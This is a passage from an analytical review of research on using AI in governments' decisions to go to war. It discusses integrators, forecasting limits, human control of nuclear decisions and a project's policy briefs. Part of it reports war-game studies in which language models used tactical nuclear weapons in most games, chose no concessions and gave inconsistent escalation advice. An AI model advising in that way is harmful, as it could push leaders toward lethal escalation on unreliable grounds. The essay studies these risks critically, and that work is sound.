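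Sarah Logan expects AI to leave gaps in such records and proposes that investigators borrow rules of evidence from international criminal law to assign responsibility without complete documents. Osonde Osoba proposes a minimal governance standard for military organisations that combine people and AI, which he thinks would help create a culture of accountability.

### The people between developers and users

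Whether AI disrupts an organisation depends partly on the people who install it. In *Integrators at war*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) call these people integrators. They include project managers, lawyers, security specialists and interface designers, and work between the developers who build a system and the ministers, generals and advisers who use it. Integrators tell developers what users need, check that the system fits with existing procedures and other sources of intelligence, and make sure users can interpret its output.

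Müller and colleagues illustrate the need for integrators with an incident from 2025, when senior US officials used the commercial messaging app Signal to discuss a coming military operation in Yemen and accidentally added a journalist to the group. One official's iPhone had stored a wrong number after an automatic contact suggestion; nobody had broken the app's encryption. Müller and colleagues think well-trained integrators would have spotted the danger beforehand. The case involves no AI, but it shows that sound technology can fail because of how an organisation uses it.

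AI for decisions on war would be harder to integrate than a secure messaging system. A messaging failure can come to light when an enemy reads a coded message and acts on it, but if a government starts a war on an AI system's advice, nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. Developers also have little data, because each war involves many decisions to use force but only one decision to start it. Integrators can't easily test different versions either, since the system has only a handful of users and they change with each government.

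Users may also resist a system that shows them how complicated a question is. When the US military tried out planning software in 2003, users kept asking for one simple way to enter information and avoided the richer method the tool offered. This supports Erskine's worry that leaders will treat a single figure as an answer, and suggests that some of the pressure for single figures will come from leaders themselves.

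Müller and colleagues propose ten "pillars" of responsible integration, from initial planning through documentation and explainability to emergency response. One pillar is falsifiability, which they acknowledge is nearly impossible for advice on starting a war. Authority may be an even greater problem, because users outrank integrators and can overrule or dismiss them, so an integrator who sees a fault may keep quiet. In the Signal case, the officials could have kept using the app even if a competent integrator had told them not to.

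Three other papers also focus on institutions, as either the source of the problem or the remedy. Miah Hammond-Errey argues that states which depend on a few US technology companies for AI could lose some of their autonomy in deciding whether to go to war. Yee-Kuang Heng recommends training decision-makers and reorganising the settings they work in, to guard against groupthink and the loss of human judgement. Mitja Sienknecht, in an article of her own, proposes an advisory AI oversight body to make her earlier idea of proxy responsibility workable.

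### Support for commanders or a loss of wisdom

Karina Vold and Neil Renic both accept that people often judge badly in war, but they disagree about whether AI would help. Vold plays devil's advocate by looking for AI's possible benefits. She accepts that the risks are serious and does not recommend that any government use it.

She writes about the senior commanders who tell political leaders what military options they have. In a study based on 30 interviews, current and former NATO commanders and staff officers described making key planning decisions by professional judgement, discretion and intuition. A 2023 US Army handbook warns that commanders tend to leave out important guidance as an operation goes on, because they are tired and short of time. If time is extremely short, the handbook allows them to develop a single course of action.

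Vold suggests that AI could compare terrain, weather, forces and risks to civilians, and rank more options than a hurried staff could. It could also produce diagrams that help commanders picture a situation, and wearable devices could warn commanders of stress or lack of sleep. There is good evidence that fatigue harms decisions, but Vold cites no trial in which such tools improved a decision to go to war. The handbook is about planning operations whose aim is already fixed.

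In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026) considers two principles that seem well suited to calculation. One holds that a state should not go to war without a reasonable prospect of success. The other discourages limited force, such as a single missile strike, when it is likely to escalate into open war. He concedes that people have a dismal record of predicting either success or escalation. In February 2022, for instance, Russian and Western experts widely expected Ukraine to fall quickly.

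Renic's main objection is that a model can't determine what success means. For Ukraine it could mean recovering Crimea, recovering the territory lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state, and the odds differ for each. A model that forecast a quick NATO victory in Libya in 2011 would have been correct, but the country then fell apart. Renic also recalls that American officials in Vietnam relied on enemy body counts and underestimated their opponents' will to fight. He fears that AI would encourage this habit of treating war as an engineering problem, and so weaken the sense of tragedy that he defended in the first collection.

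The Vietnam example can also count against Renic's argument, because those officials made their mistake without AI. It shows that numbers can mislead leaders, but not that AI would make the problem worse. Renic finds signs of that in reports that Israeli personnel using the Lavender targeting system spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike. He accepts that the parallel is imperfect, since they were approving targets in a war that had already begun.

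His criticism applies to some of Vold's proposals more than others. A device that warns a general to sleep before advising the cabinet leaves the moral questions unchanged. Software that cuts a list of twenty options to three is more worrying, because the cabinet may never discuss the other seventeen, one of which might have been to keep negotiating.

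## Erskine and Miller's case and their advice to governments, 2024 to 2026

Most of the project's papers examine what would happen if leaders used AI when deciding on war. In their 2026 introduction, Erskine and Miller argue that leaders will use it, and call its direct contribution to these decisions "imminent and inevitable". They give three reasons: AI's spread in other fields, states' need to keep up with their rivals, and technology companies' military business, a reason they added in 2026.

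### Whether direct use is inevitable

AI already supports or replaces human decisions in criminal justice, medical diagnosis and aviation. Erskine and Miller think it would be an obvious asset in decisions on war too, since leaders have to assess threats, predict what an adversary will do and estimate the consequences of acting or waiting. The comparison is a poor guide to how well AI would perform, because a hospital can check thousands of diagnoses against what later happened to the patients, while no government has a comparable record of decisions to start wars. The comparison is a better guide to whether officials will use AI anyway. An adviser who drafts routine briefings with a chatbot may well ask it about a border crisis, and in late 2025 the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, launched its own generative AI platform with a version of Google's Gemini.

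The prediction is very likely right if direct influence includes an adviser asking a general-purpose model about war, and this may already have happened without anyone outside government knowing. But AI's spread through hospitals is weak evidence that a cabinet will receive a recommendation from a system built to advise on war. Erskine and Miller do not separate these two kinds of influence, so evidence for the weaker claim can seem to support the stronger one.

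Pressure from rivals is strongest where speed brings an advantage. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that in the war against Iran, US Central Command used a system called Maven to get targeting information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. But those commanders were choosing targets in a war that had already begun. Speed also helps in automated self-defence, but it helps much less when a government spends weeks debating an invasion. Governments have also resisted the pressure when the result frightened them. Handing nuclear retaliation to a machine could in principle strengthen deterrence, but Erskine and Miller see very little inclination anywhere to do it.

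They also give a reason to discount some of the pressure. They think American technology companies help to create the AI "race" they say they are in, partly because talk of national survival helps the companies lobby against regulation. OpenAI, for example, told the US government that the race would effectively be over if American companies could not train on copyrighted material. If companies have exaggerated the race, governments are freer to refuse than the word "inevitable" suggests. Two of the project's members, Zena Assaad and Neil Renic, seem open to this view. One question in the Australian Army Research Centre's *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a journal issue they edited with Jessica Dorsey, is whether the military AI arms race is as inevitable as people often describe it.

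The newest part of Erskine and Miller's case rests on the conduct of AI companies. In January 2024 OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses, although it still prohibited weapons development. That November, Anthropic joined the data firm Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to offer its Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies, and Meta made its Llama models available for similar work. OpenAI formed a partnership with the defence company Anduril in December. In February 2025 Google removed its pledges not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Erskine and Miller conclude that AI-informed deliberation over war has become part of these companies' business model.

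This shows that companies want to sell such systems, and it removes one obstacle from a few years earlier. It is weaker evidence of what heads of government want to buy. Palantir promised that its system would help "officials in their decision-making processes", a sales claim that could describe almost any office software. The agreement with Anduril was mainly about air defence. Since the companies reversed their policies within about a year, they or their customers could do so again.

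Erskine and Miller concede that their proposal "remains speculative", though they think the speculation is informed by changes elsewhere and by existing technology. A forecast can be both speculative and confident, but they set no date and name no event that would prove theirs wrong. Official secrecy would also hide most of the evidence for or against it.

The word "inevitable" also fits awkwardly with the project's policy advice, which includes a call to prohibit the automation of decisions to use force. The two are consistent if some use of AI is unavoidable but governments can still choose which uses to allow, which is how Erskine and Miller treat nuclear launch. But elsewhere they call AI's direct contribution in general "imminent and inevitable", and then describe automated self-defence as one of its two forms. A defence minister could take that as a reason to buy such a system before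 a rival does, much the same effect that Erskine and Miller criticise in the companies' talk of a race.

### Machines that appear to reason

Erskine and Miller fear that leaders will voluntarily give up responsibility because machines seem to think. They are not worried about machines escaping human control. Large language models now imitate human writing so well that people often cannot tell the difference. Erskine and Miller say the models only predict which symbol is likely to come next, so people who say that a model sometimes makes things up misunderstand it. In their view, the models "always make things up", and the result sometimes happens to match reality.

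A leader who mistakes this imitation for thought could trust a recommendation as the product of careful reflection, which would add to automation bias. The leader could also treat the system as an agent that can share the blame, the risk Erskine had earlier called misplaced responsibility.

This account of how the models work does not establish how reliable their output is. Developers also now train models to do more than predict text, rewarding them for correct answers to problems with checkable solutions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had AI models play rival leaders in simulated nuclear crises and predict each other's next moves. The predictions were generally accurate, so a system that works by statistical inference can anticipate an opponent. But some predictions failed when it mattered most. In one game, Claude was close to victory and expected only a nuclear demonstration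 from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which instead threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. The models were also predicting other models, and a real government may be harder to predict.

Some of Erskine and Miller's conclusions depend on the forecasts being poor. If a model has a better record than the cabinet's own analysts, it is sensible to give its forecast more weight than theirs, but only as much as its record justifies. Good forecasting would also weaken Erskine's earlier argument that a prediction of attack leaves out the alternatives, because officials could compare forecasts of the chance of an invasion if they sent troops to the border and if they opened talks.

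Other conclusions hold even if a model has a good forecasting record. When a well-calibrated model gives a 70 per cent chance of invasion, no invasion follows in about three cases out of ten, and somebody has to decide whether those odds justify killing people. Renic's objection that a model cannot decide what counts as success also still applies, and nobody can hold the model to account if the war is unjust. A government could not explain a particular forecast to Parliament or the UN Security Council just by citing the model's record.

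A good forecasting record may not carry over to a real crisis, either. An adversary planning an attack will try to hide it and may feed false information to any model it knows about. A government's response to a forecast can also change the outcome. If the government mobilises because a model predicts war, its neighbour may attack out of fear, and the forecast will look correct.

### Why a person in the loop is not enough

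Governments have come closest to agreement on nuclear weapons. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions on nuclear use. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the principle in November 2024.

Erskine and Miller think having this human in the loop is the only sensible arrangement, but that it is not enough. A president could keep sole authority to launch and still depend on AI to provide the warning, interpret the adversary's aims and list the options. If the president cannot understand or check any of this, the decision may amount to approving the computer's output. They add that it matters who the human is, and mention Putin and Trump.

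They also doubt that there would be only one loop. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them rivals, and each could develop its own AI. A president might then receive several conflicting machine assessments during a crisis, or one report that blends them and hides the disagreement. Erskine and Miller expect this to worsen the problems of deference and opacity. Visible disagreement could also help, because it would clearly show a leader that the answer is uncertain. Agreement may be more dangerous if several agencies have bought the same company's model and the president mistakes their matching answers for independent confirmation.

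AI could also change a leader's decision without giving advice. Better sensors and faster analysis might make it easier to find missiles on mobile launchers or submarines at sea. Erskine and Miller do not expect this to make a disarming first strike possible in the foreseeable future. But like Zala in the first collection, they worry that a state might use its weapons early out of doubt alone about whether they would survive an attack.

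### How AI models behave in war games

Erskine and Miller's argument is about how people treat AI advice. Researchers outside the project have studied what AI models choose in simulated nuclear crises.

Payne had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and privately chose an action from a list of 30, which ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The three models used tactical nuclear weapons in between 64 and 86 per cent of their games. None chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because random accidents in the simulation made its chosen actions more severe.

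GPT-5.2 also used tactical nuclear weapons more often under a deadline, in all of its games with one compared with 17 per cent of those without. Payne warns that a model which seems restrained in one test may be aggressive in another. However, the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios themselves.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result from Payne's. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute, set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. The players avoided war, even after one side gained new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson explicitly told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suspect that the aims of a game cause escalation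 more than any disposition in the model does. They ran each of the three versions only a few times and accept that they cannot tell whether the aims or the free choice of moves explains the difference.

Jensen and colleagues had a much larger sample and a simpler task. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, and at Scale AI, which sells AI to the US military. They wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and varied the country and the wording. They gave every version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, and to use them in under 2 per cent. They chose one or the other in an average of 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent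 when advising the United States.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question matched only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This inconsistency strengthens the case that a human in the loop is not enough, because a minister who sees one answer cannot tell that the model might give the opposite advice if asked again. Officials could reduce the problem by running each question many times and reporting the spread of answers.

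None of this shows that AI advice would make a real government more likely to go to war. Jensen and colleagues did not put their scenarios to human experts, so nobody can say whether 8 to 23 per cent is high. The models in Payne's games were playing leaders who could win or lose, not advising them. Newer models have since replaced many of those in both studies. The large gap between Payne's rate of nuclear use and that of Jensen and colleagues suggests that the design of the exercise matters a great deal. If so, whoever writes an AI adviser's instructions could influence its advice as much as the company that built the model.

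### A gap in international rules

Governments have mostly discussed military AI in terms of weapons. A UN group of experts has worked on lethal autonomous weapons, and a US-led declaration that 51 states had signed by November 2023 refers to the law on how wars are fought. Erskine and Miller call the neglect of decisions to start wars a "regulatory blind spot". Software that advises a cabinet does not look like a weapon, and the same model may also have civilian uses. Governments keep their deliberations on war secret and are unlikely to welcome limits on them.

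Those last two reasons would make any rule hard to enforce. A state could promise not to consult AI on war, and nobody outside would know if it broke the promise, whereas inspectors can examine a missile. Rules about automated systems seem more practical, since rivals may be able to observe how those systems respond.

Erskine and Miller see some progress. In September 2024, 61 states supported a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" at a summit in Seoul. It mentions the UN Charter and the risk that AI will lower the threshold for conflict. In December, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General, in resolution 79/239, to collect views on military AI with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons.

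### Nineteen briefs for Canberra and the UN

The project had already taken its own proposals to officials. At a one-day roundtable at ANU in July 2024, nine senior Australian civil servants and military officers commented on drafts. Five came from the Department of Defence, two from Foreign Affairs and Trade, and one each from Home Affairs and from Industry, Science and Resources. None came from the prime minister's department, which supports the cabinet when it considers going to war.

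Erskine's team then sent the UN an abridged version of its advice to the Department of Defence, as a submission under resolution 79/239. The full report followed in August 2025, with nineteen briefs by the project's members. The most common recommendation is education. Erskine wants political and military leaders to learn that AI systems produce data-driven guesses, and wants designers to build in reminders that responsibility stays with people. She also proposes "supplementary responsibilities of restraint", new international norms on whether and when a state may use AI to judge if a war is permissible.

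Several briefs are more specific. Ashley Deeks advises the Department of Defence to write contracts that let it see a supplier's data and training methods. She also suggests that Australia and its Five Eyes intelligence partners test how their systems behave towards one another, as allies and as adversaries. Sarah Logan recommends including the national security agencies in the government's wider discussions of AI safety instead of exempting them. Miah Hammond-Errey asks for research into which foreign technology Australia depends on, and for public investment in domestic alternatives where it needs them.

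The report does not rank or reconcile the recommendations, and some conflict. Jenny Davis would prohibit the automation of decisions to use force. Deeks advises states not to replace people with machines unless the machines are more accurate, partly because an adversary may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's. She also asks senior leaders to say when delegation is acceptable, which assumes that it sometimes is. The difference matters most in cyber defence. Davis's ban would rule out an automatic counter-strike serious enough to count as a use of force, however well it performed in tests, while Deeks's condition might allow it.

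Davis's rule is easier to apply than Deeks's, which would require a government to measure how accurately people and machines recognise the start of a war. There are too few real cases for that. The government could use simulations, but Deeks has described how two states might test their systems carefully and still miss the situation that causes an accident. For a system that could start a war on its own, a ban seems the safer default, with narrow exceptions for purely defensive actions such as shooting down an incoming missile.

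Osonde Osoba disagrees with some colleagues about the drawbacks of oversight. He supports governance programmes for military AI, but describes a hypothetical case in which inefficient programmes slow a state's decisions enough to weaken its threat to respond. Mitja Sienknecht, by contrast, wants an oversight body to advise during the decision, and Assaad and Elizabeth Williams suggest an independent regulator. Osoba's worry is reasonable for a missile attack that leaves minutes to respond, but much less persuasive for a decision to invade another country, where delay may be the main benefit of oversight. A regulator that reviews systems before deployment would also not delay leaders in a crisis.

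Similar disagreements appear elsewhere in the report. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian major general, wants AI to help armed forces learn and adapt faster. Renic wants some slack and inefficiency left in the process, so that people can respond when something happens that the software can't handle. Paul Lushenko recommends policies that would increase officers' trust in AI, while Yee-Kuang Heng wants officials to question its output routinely. Lushenko and Heng could both be right if trust depended on a system's tested performance, but neither explains how to measure performance when the advice is about starting a war. None of the nineteen proposes the inexpensive precaution of running a model repeatedly and showing leaders how much its answers vary.

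### What became of the advice

The clearest sign of uptake is a summary of the project's recommendations, about seven pages long, in the UN Secretary-General's report of June 2025. The report's purpose was to summarise views submitted by governments and organisations, so this gave the project's ideas an official audience but was not an endorsement.

Erskine and Miller go further, writing that the UN's wider focus "has been both prompted and foreshadowed by the articles in this special issue". The publication of the second collection cannot have prompted the resolution, because the General Assembly adopted it in December 2024 and the articles are dated 2025 or later. "Foreshadowed" is fair, since the first collection had appeared in June 2024 and contributors had discussed drafts for the second that July. The earlier work might have influenced diplomats, but Erskine and Miller offer no evidence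 that it did. The submission itself was a response to the UN's request.

The Australian roundtable shows that the project had access to senior officials, but not that they changed any policy. The Army Research Centre's journal issue shows that two of the project's members still have a military audience, although the issue is mostly about AI on the battlefield. The project's conference roundtable on 4 June 2026, for which Erskine and Miller reused the title question "Computer Says 'War'?", was again meant to propose policies. The war-game studies by Jensen and colleagues and by League and Dawson appeared in the following three months, too late to be used in the August 2025 report.
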